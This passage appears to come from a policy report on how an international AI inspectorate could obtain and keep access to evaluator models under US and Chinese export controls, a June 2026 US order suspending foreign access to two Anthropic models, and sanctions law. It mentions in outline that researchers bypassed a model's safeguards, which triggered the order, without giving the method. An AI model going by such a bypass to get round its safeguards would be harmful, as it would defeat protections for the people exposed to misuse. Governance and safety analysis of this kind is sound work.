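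Other providers sometimes extend access too. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. A Google customer mentions a notice that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" on Google's business platform (*Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*). Public pressure can also restore access for a while. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after subscribers asked for more time, then announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model there about two weeks later (OpenAI, 2026).

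An inspectorate could ask for a contractual right to have an old version restored when a finding is disputed. That would cost the provider much less than keeping the model in constant service, and Anthropic, at least, should still have the weights. But the weights would remain on the company's computers, so its home state could still forbid it to run them for the inspectorate.

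## Export controls on model weights

An inspectorate with its own copy of the weights would depend much less on the provider, which could no longer refuse its requests or retire the model. But a company that sends weights abroad is exporting technology, and its home state may require a licence. The United States had such a requirement from January 2025 to November 2026 but never enforced it. China proposed one in October 2026. Neither requirement covered ordinary API access.

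### How a control list works

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods, software and technology that need a licence for export to some or all destinations. Each entry has a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. BIS created the number 4E091 for model weights, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

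An exporter first finds the number that fits its item and checks whether that number needs a licence for the country in question. It then checks the recipient and the intended use, because exports to some recipients or for some uses need a licence whatever the item is. If the exporter needs a licence and no exception covers the export, it must apply for one. The regulations often require officials to start from a presumption of approval or of denial. Items under US jurisdiction that match no entry are classed as EAR99, and companies can send them to most countries without a licence.

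US export law covers sending a file abroad, *reexporting* it from one foreign country to another, and transferring it to a different user in the same country. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as a *deemed export* to that person's country, even if the technology stays where it is. These rules could all affect an inspectorate that employs Chinese inspectors and moves its equipment between laboratories.

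China's list has two parts. Companies may not export prohibited technologies at all, and they need a licence to export restricted ones.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created 4E091 to control the weights of certain advanced closed models.

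A model came under 4E091 only if its training had used at least 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps). Models with published weights were exempt. So was any closed model whose training had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model that matched the best published one on widely used benchmarks. A company could ask BIS to confirm that its model was exempt.

The threshold therefore rose whenever somebody published a better open-weight model. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, 4E091 would mostly have covered the newest models of a few companies. Those are also the models an inspectorate would want for its hardest tests.

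The rule, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence to send 4E091 weights to any country. Organisations with headquarters in the United States or one of 18 favoured places, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely and were not located in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials were to refuse licences by default for users with headquarters anywhere else.

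Choosing a European provider would not necessarily have avoided the rule, because it also covered weights that a company trained outside the United States on advanced chips subject to US export law. Such a model remained controlled even after it was fine-tuned or compressed.

### Could an inspectorate in Vienna have received the weights?

If an inspectorate in Vienna, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has its headquarters, had asked an American company for a copy of its newest closed model, the model would have come under 4E091 and the company would have needed a licence unless the exception applied. Neither Austria nor Switzerland was among the favoured places, so an application to send the model to Vienna or Geneva would have faced a presumption of denial.

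BIS could still have granted a licence. US regulations also have an exception for some official bodies, including the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates, but it covers only the bodies it lists, so the US would probably have had to amend the regulations to include a new AI inspectorate.

The Hague would have been a much better choice. The Netherlands was on the list, so an inspectorate with its headquarters there could apparently have used the exception, although the drafters probably had companies in mind. It would then have had to store the weights under these conditions, among others:

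- An assessor accredited by the US government's cloud security programme had to certify the data centre every year, and BIS could see the result.
- The weights had to be on dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data.
- The operator had to limit how fast information could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow API.
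- The server area could have no windows, and it needed either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- Nobody who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country was to have unescorted access.

The last condition would have been hard for a treaty body to accept. The rule did not require a deemed-export licence for permanent employees of an organisation in a favoured country, so Chinese nationals on the permanent staff could have worked with the model. But a Chinese arms control inspector has probably worked for the Chinese government, and so would have needed an escort in the inspectorate's own data centre, possibly while the inspectorate was testing a Chinese model. The rule was also unclear about inspectors on short loan from a member state.

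The inspectors could not have moved the copy freely either. The exception did not cover locations in China, so they would have needed a licence to take a machine with the weights to a laboratory in Beijing. Without one, the Chinese developer would have had to bring its model to The Hague or accept a remote connection.

A French or American company could probably have received the weights in its own secure data centre in Austria and run the model for an inspectorate in Vienna. The rule's guidelines for approved data-centre operators stated that they did not prohibit API access, and that this would change only if the United States put equivalent restrictions on computers within its borders. So an inspectorate in Vienna or Geneva could have kept using the model through an API, even though it would almost certainly not have got the weights.

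The rule also exempted publication, so a company could have released its weights publicly without a licence but would have needed one to give a private, guarded copy to an inspectorate in Geneva. The exemption makes some sense, since open publication supports research and lets everyone examine the model.

### From non-enforcement to removal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

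The department only began repealing the rule that month, and the rule, including 4E091, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Many commentaries say that the repeal was completed then. The department's announcement was ambiguous, since it wrote in the web version that it had "announced" a rescission and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a decision of 12 May 2026, the GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet final, so there was nothing to review, and the AI Diffusion Rule remained "legally in effect". But it found that the refusal to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, because it was a settled policy that applied to everyone. The department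 therefore had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect.

The Commerce Department argued that it was merely telling the public how it would use its discretion. The GAO rejected this argument because the department had announced a blanket policy, with no draft and no request for comments. But the GAO cannot order a department to enforce a rule.

A provider that shipped controlled weights to Geneva during those months would have broken a rule that nobody was enforcing. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions for compliance". A cautious company would probably have refused an inspectorate's request, because a later administration might have enforced the rule against old shipments. The uncertainty also affected chips. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to confirm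 that a licence requirement from 2023 still applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the department had dropped enforcement. A final rule had gone to the White House for review in late February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog on chemical security rules.

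Closed weights now have no classification number of their own. Most would presumably fall under EAR99, so a provider could send them to Vienna or Geneva without a licence. But the Commerce Department can control one company's models by letter, without an entry on the list, as it did in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

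Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an inspectorate could have checked the list of countries, chosen The Hague as its seat and known roughly what it had to build. It can now choose almost any seat, but without a published threshold or exception, it can't predict when a letter might come.

### What the November 2026 rule controls

The rule that removed 4E091 also introduced a control on remote access to chips. BIS (2026) wanted to stop companies from getting around restrictions on physical shipments by renting computing power in third countries.

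According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement applies anywhere in the world. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power, or roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count together.

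An inspectorate in Vienna is not a Chinese company, so its own use of an American model would not trigger this control. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe might trigger it, because running a Chinese developer's model there on American chips could count as providing computing power to or for a Chinese company. Testing one model would probably take far fewer than 760 H100s, but if the inspectorate rented space from a large cloud company, that company's other Chinese customers might already have pushed it over the threshold. The licence requirement could then affect new chips for the inspection as well.

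The control also applies to later transfers and changes of use, so a data centre cannot avoid it by buying chips first and taking on Chinese customers afterwards. Centres that already provided significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January.

Location matters for chips too, though in a different way than for weights. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American users. Singapore might otherwise have been an obvious place for American and Chinese inspectors to meet. Advanced chips do not generally need a licence to go to Austria or Switzerland.

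### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48. It proposed adding 40 technologies to the export list, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. The final list may differ from the draft.

Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports the thresholds for large models. The core technology of a model would be restricted if the model met any one of these tests:

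- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The first test uses the same number as the American rule, but the Chinese draft is broader because a model only has to meet one test to be covered. A model could drop out of the top ten when a competitor released something better. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is covered, and two companies might well use different rankings.

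A separate criterion concerns training data. Chinese law distinguishes "important data", whose leak could harm national security or the public interest, from the more sensitive "core data". Companies would need a licence to export a model that was trained on important data and provides services, and they could not export one trained on core data. These rules would apply to models of any size, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (Yuyuan Tantian 玉渊谭天, 2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. An inspectorate could not tell by testing a model whether it was trained on such data, so it would have to ask the provider.

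Some restrictions would affect an inspectorate's methods as well as its model. The draft prohibits exports of technology for using AI to generate malicious code and restricts exports of technology for using AI to find software vulnerabilities. Inspectors might want to use both kinds of technology to test a rival's model for dangerous cyber abilities. According to Rong, the draft also restricts some technology for AI agents, including tool-use technology that supports at least 200 outside tools and chooses the right one at least 90% of the time. An inspectorate might therefore get a licence for a model's weights and still need another for the software that lets the model carry out audits.

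**What counts as an export.** In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026), a Q&A carried by the state broadcaster, a ministry spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to abroad. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a provider using its own cloud there, where the risk is easier to control, could get an automatic licence. Use through an API, an app, a web page or subscription software would not count, nor would lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

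**Open releases.** The draft doesn't cover technology that companies have already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Future open releases would need a licence, which companies would get automatically and, according to the spokesperson, almost immediately. The licence requirement would still allow the government to intervene if it changed its policy.

These exemptions would cover much of what an inspectorate might want from China. Rong lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as models above 2 trillion parameters. The open versions of Kimi and Qwen would be exempt, but ERNIE would be restricted because it is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but would meet the top-ten test. It would still be exempt because its developer has published the full weights.

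Since 16 October, exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies, and they must continue to do so until the revised list takes effect. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control. It also applies to exports that were already under way on that date. The exporter has to name the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. A company would therefore have to register a copy licensed to an inspectorate in Geneva if the model met one of the tests.

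The duty seems to have been easy to meet so far. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. But the commentary was written to reassure foreign readers and markets, and the two companies were not supplying a body that might inspect Chinese laboratories.

An inspectorate could not easily avoid these rules by using a model from a Chinese company that had moved abroad. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Meta. Rong describes how the Chinese government prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. That case concerned foreign investment and predates the draft, but it suggests that the Chinese government would remain interested in a company's technology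 after the company moved abroad.

Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the Chinese draft has no list of favoured countries, and the spokesperson said it was not aimed at any country. An inspectorate in Geneva would therefore start from the same position as one in The Hague. But the spokesperson promised easier exports for some joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, including technology sharing and rule-making. An inspectorate might benefit if China treated the inspectorate's work as one of those projects.

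### API access or a copy

The table compares the options of an inspectorate in Vienna or Geneva under the three sets of rules, assuming the model is strong enough to meet the tests.

| Arrangement | US AI Diffusion Rule, removed November 2026 | US rules since 19 November 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Not prohibited | No control through the list; a letter can restrict it | Not an export |
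| Copy on the inspectorate's machines | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | No entry for weights; a letter can require a licence | Licence needed; registration for now |
| Copy run by a host | No licence if the host came from a favoured country and met the storage conditions | No entry for weights; chips may need a licence if the host has many Chinese customers | Automatic licence possible on the provider's own cloud abroad |
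| Open-weight model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if already public; automatic licence for new releases |

Both governments have been more lenient towards API access than towards exports of weights because the provider keeps the weights. If a government changes its mind about a customer, the provider can end API access, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of exported weights.

The list no longer prevents a provider from delivering a copy of an American model, so the main obstacle is now that the provider may be unwilling to hand over its weights. An inspectorate that can persuade a provider should ask for delivery early, because a future rule could bring back a control on weights. The Commerce Department promised a replacement when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. A copy already in Vienna would keep running, although new restrictions could bar the inspectorate from moving it to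 another country. The same would apply to a copy that a third party held in reserve.

For a Chinese model, the choice depends mainly on whether the weights are public. If they are, the inspectorate can download them now and keep several copies, and the draft would not restrict those weights even if China later restricted the company's newer models. If the weights are closed, a licensed copy would be safer than API access but harder to arrange, because the inspectorate would need the Chinese government's permission.

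## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order barring all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. It applied even to those who only used the models through an API, although the control lists had made API access look like the safer way for a foreign inspectorate to use an American model. The order lasted 18 days. No inspectorate was among the customers, but the case is the nearest real example of an export control stopping work that depends on a rented model.

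### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped the company attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

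Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

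Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models kept working.

Lutnick had ordered only the exclusion of foreigners, so a provider that had checked its users' nationalities in advance could have kept serving Americans. That would not have helped a foreign inspectorate, and it might have hurt it, because American customers would have had less reason to press for the order's withdrawal.

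### Two accounts of the flaw

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. They disagree about how much this mattered.

The government's case came mostly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. As *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises that case, a partner that both sides trusted demonstrated the bypass, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his letter, Lutnick instead emphasised a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he did not explain what had created that risk.

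Anthropic replied on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If these results are right, keeping Fable away from Chinese military intelligence would have achieved nothing on these particular tasks.

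Anthropic's account is better supported than the government's, partly because the government published no evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and its comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model. A more determined attacker might have got further with the same method.

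In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call, after press reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which Anthropic says praised its safeguards.

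Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Nobody has shown that the earlier dispute caused the order. But an inspectorate would have to consider its provider's relations with the home state, because it could lose access to the evaluator model over a quarrel it has no part in.

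### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the letter arrived. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, saying that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls stayed in place for everyone else and for Fable 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), all of the approved organisations were American.

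Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day, but the foreign partners in its Mythos programme had to wait longer for access.

| Who could use the model | 9 June | 12 June | 26 June | 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone | Nobody | Nobody | Everyone, with stricter filters |
| Mythos 5, American partners | A small group | Nobody | Approved organisations | Approved organisations |
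| Mythos 5, foreign partners | Unclear; the EU had an offer | Nobody | Nobody | Still waiting |

In return, Anthropic made three commitments that Lutnick recorded in his letter. The company would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and tell the government about malicious activity. In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, prompt notice of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and computing power for government research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

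Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition could cover almost anything. Spencer Fane, a law firm which represented a customer that sued over the order, points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing control and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The full terms of Anthropic's commitments are not public, so a customer cannot tell when the company is close to breaking them.

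The government can also get a similar result without a letter. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because officials asked it to. The president's executive order of 2 June made cooperation before a release voluntary, but Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate.

### A licence requirement sent by letter

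Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, even if nothing on the control list requires one. The requirement takes effect immediately. BIS does not have to publish a draft, invite comments or release the letter, and outsiders know the wording of this one only because journalists obtained copies.

The company can then apply for a licence through BIS's online system, citing the letter. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* says the requirement was to last until BIS changed or cancelled it in another letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but Kessler said that BIS does not need their formal approval to send such a letter, and they did not review this one. An inspectorate that relied on good relations with American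 diplomats might therefore find that the diplomats had not known about the letter either.

The Commerce Department had used these letters fairly regularly, mainly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the letters as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

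Lutnick cited two legal provisions:

- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)**, part of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries. They include China, Russia and Venezuela.

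The second provision fits the order badly, because the order also covers people with no link to Russian intelligence, such as a Dutch inspector. The department could argue that any foreign user might pass a model's answers on, so only a worldwide requirement would stop diversion. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but the firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

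The firm also suggested a more predictable method. BIS could use a temporary category for technologies not yet on the list and publish a control with technical thresholds that apply to every developer.

### Is using a model an export?

Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's computers, so the order could lawfully stop customers abroad from using the model only if Anthropic was exporting something by responding to their requests.

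Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's dangerous answers, and any use of the running model.

The weights are the easiest case, because they are clearly technology. But a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, since API customers never receive the weights. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the people needed to fix the flaw.

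A ban on all use needs a broader argument. For foreigners inside the United States, the department would need the deemed-export rule, which applies only when a company releases controlled technology or source code. The dispute is over whether answering a prompt counts as a release, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to it is not necessarily enough. A Fable user never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design.

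BIS had also taken this view of cloud services. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it held that using software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the order arrived.

The government's best counterargument probably rests on distillation. If customers can copy a model's abilities from its outputs, access does give away part of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. An engineer can, with a lot of work, work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation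 should not turn use of a model into a release. The argument is good but not decisive, because the drafters expressly excluded object code and nobody has yet written an exclusion for AI models.

The remaining theory applies export controls to the models' answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items. If some hacking tools are controlled items, an answer that helps someone build one may be controlled technology. A provider that sends such an answer abroad has plainly sent something, so this theory avoids the argument about release. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not a type of answer, and it did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help to build. Most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify a total ban under this theory, the department would have to show that Anthropic's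 filters could not block the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagree about whether they could.

Anthropic might also have had an exemption for Fable, because the regulations generally don't cover software that a company has already distributed widely. The Harvard essay calls this argument plausible. The exemption would be much harder to claim for Mythos 5, the version an inspectorate would probably want, because only a small group could use it.

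### The bill and the lawsuit

Congress has been considering a bill that would settle much of this. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). It would let BIS require licences for remote access as well as for exports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* covers foreign persons who use a network to reach an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's physical location.

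The bill mainly aims to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips through the cloud, but in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, IAPS expects that it could also affect how BIS treats AI models. The bill casts doubt on whether the Commerce Department already has the power to control remote access. When two senators introduced their version in December 2025, the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) stated that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access". Congress would seem to have little reason to grant a power the department already had, although legislators do sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that is in doubt.

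The bill was still pending at the end of June. BIS did not need it for its November rule on remote use of chips, because that rule requires a licence to ship the chips. BIS cannot do the same for a model that stays in the United States. An inspectorate's use of such a model from Vienna through an API would clearly meet the bill's definition of remote access. If the bill became law, it would largely remove the best legal argument against another order like June's.

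The American firm Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It asked the court to cancel and block the order. Legion had built its platform around the model and claimed a "contractual right and license" to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and that Fable and its answers might count as "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects.

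Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. As a result, no court decided whether remote use of a model is an export, and the department can rely on the same theory again. Any short order may end before a court can rule on it. Legion took 11 days to file its complaint, and the government withdrew the order a week later.

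### What happened to foreign public bodies

The European Union is the clearest case. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". ENISA was only beginning to test Mythos 5 in September, but the talks had been slow before the order too, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the order caused.

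The published wording of the order made no exception for allied governments, but it is not publicly known whether Britain's AI Security Institute was still using either model on 12 June or had to stop any work.

Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council writes that African governments learned of the order from the news. She adds that few institutions anywhere depended on the models, which had been out for only a few days, so the case shows how quickly a state can end access but not what a cutoff would do to an established user. She also draws a comparison with the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and some American companies sold weakened versions of their products abroad. That precedent is more worrying for an inspectorate, which could keep its account but have to work with a weaker evaluator if governments handled AI models the same way.

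No foreign public body appears to have published an account of what it lost in June. It is also unclear whether Anthropic applied for a licence for any such body, or how officials would have judged an application. The answers matter a great deal to an inspectorate, because a quick licence for public bodies would have made the order much less dangerous.

### An inspectorate under the same order

If an inspectorate in Vienna with 100 inspectors, ten of them American, had been using Mythos 5 through an API, Lutnick's wording would have cut off all 100, including the Americans.

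Anthropic would have needed a licence to give the 90 foreign inspectors access, wherever they worked. If a Chinese inspector used the model during a visit to a laboratory in California, that would have counted as a deemed export to China. The American inspectors are not foreign persons, but those in Vienna or Beijing would also have lost access, because the order covered every foreign destination. Even an American inspector in California would have lost access, because the account would belong to the inspectorate, and the regulations count organisations not incorporated in the United States as foreign persons. The inspectorate therefore could not have protected itself by hiring more Americans or opening an American office.

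The letter of 26 June is more encouraging because it shows how an exemption could work. The government exempted organisations by name and included their foreign employees, so one entry in the annex could have covered the inspectorate's Chinese and Russian staff, though inspectors on loan from a member state might not count as employees. But the first list came after two weeks and contained only American organisations. An administration that feared Chinese military intelligence would probably not add a body that employs Chinese officials unless it had already promised to.

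Even after 1 July, the inspectorate would not have had quite the same evaluator. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier diverts harmless requests to Opus 4.8 more often during routine coding and debugging. An inspectorate halfway through testing coding assistants with Fable would have had to recheck its detection rates before combining its June and July results.

Other states might also have doubted the evaluator's neutrality. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). He was probably talking about security, but a Chinese delegation could quote the remark in any dispute over a finding Fable had helped produce.

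The inspectorate's own work could lead to a similar order. The June case began when outside researchers reported a way around a model's safeguards, and inspectors would look for the same kind of flaw if they tested models from the company that supplied their evaluator model. If they reported one, they might lose the evaluator model they needed for every other inspection, so they would have a reason to report it quietly or late.

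Anthropic might also mistake an inspector's tests for misuse and report the account to US officials, because it has promised to tell the government about malicious activity and misuse. Unless the inspectorate had agreed an exception in advance, those officials could learn which abilities the inspectors were testing for, and perhaps whose model they were testing.

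## Sanctions on an international body or on the firms it inspects

The June 2026 order covered every foreign user of two models. A sanctions designation names one customer, and American companies may then sell that customer almost nothing. The United States sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court during President Trump's first term and again from February 2025, and on 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the court itself. The United States could cut off an AI inspectorate's access to its evaluator model in the same way. Sanctions could also disrupt a single inspection if the United States had sanctioned the company whose model the inspectorate was testing.

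### How a designation works

The president declares a national emergency and signs an executive order that describes who may be sanctioned. The order used against the court was Executive Order 14203 of 6 February 2025. The State Department or the Treasury then chooses people and organisations that fit the description, without needing a judge's approval. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds them to its list of Specially Designated Nationals.

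Once a party is listed, Americans who hold any of its property must freeze it and report it to OFAC, according to *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on the sanctions blog Mr. Sanctions. They also may not send the listed party money, goods or services, or accept any from it. These rules bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone inside the United States. An American provider could hardly avoid them by signing the contract through an Irish subsidiary, because the parent company would still be supplying the model. The rules would also be a problem for American inspectors, since working for a listed body is a service to it.

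Foreign companies also have reason to be careful, because the United States can list them for supporting a listed party. In *Artificial Sanctions*, Thorne gives the example of Accenture, a technology firm headquartered in Dublin that has worked for the court. If the United States listed Accenture, Microsoft would have to stop dealing with it. A French AI company that relied on American cloud services or chips might drop a listed inspectorate for the same reason.

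The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, on which the order rests, sets a civil penalty of more than $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. OFAC does not have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the rules. Wilful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. Settlements in small cases are much lower. OFAC (2026) announced that a freight company, Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, would pay $175,015 for ten apparent violations. Four concerned a machine that Pegasus had helped import from a listed supplier, and six concerned its reporting duties.

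OFAC can permit dealings that a designation would otherwise forbid. A *general licence* is published, and anyone may use it if their transaction fits its terms. A *specific licence* goes to a named applicant. For example, *License No. ICC-EO14203-2025-1408722-1* went to a Washington law firm, runs until 31 August 2027 and is not transferable. OFAC can change or withdraw either kind at any time.

General licences vary widely in scope. OFAC's *General License No. 6* in the court programme lets Americans provide listed individuals with food, medicine and medical devices, and with software updates for those devices, but it would not cover updates to a listed judge's laptop. OFAC also lists a 2007 licence that let Americans carry out all transactions with the Palestinian Authority that terrorism sanctions would otherwise have prohibited.

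### Why suppliers stop before they have to

A supplier risks a fine if it interprets a sanctions licence too broadly, but loses only a customer's fees if it drops that customer unnecessarily. An inspectorate would bring a large AI company very little revenue, so the company would have little reason to study the exceptions to the sanctions.

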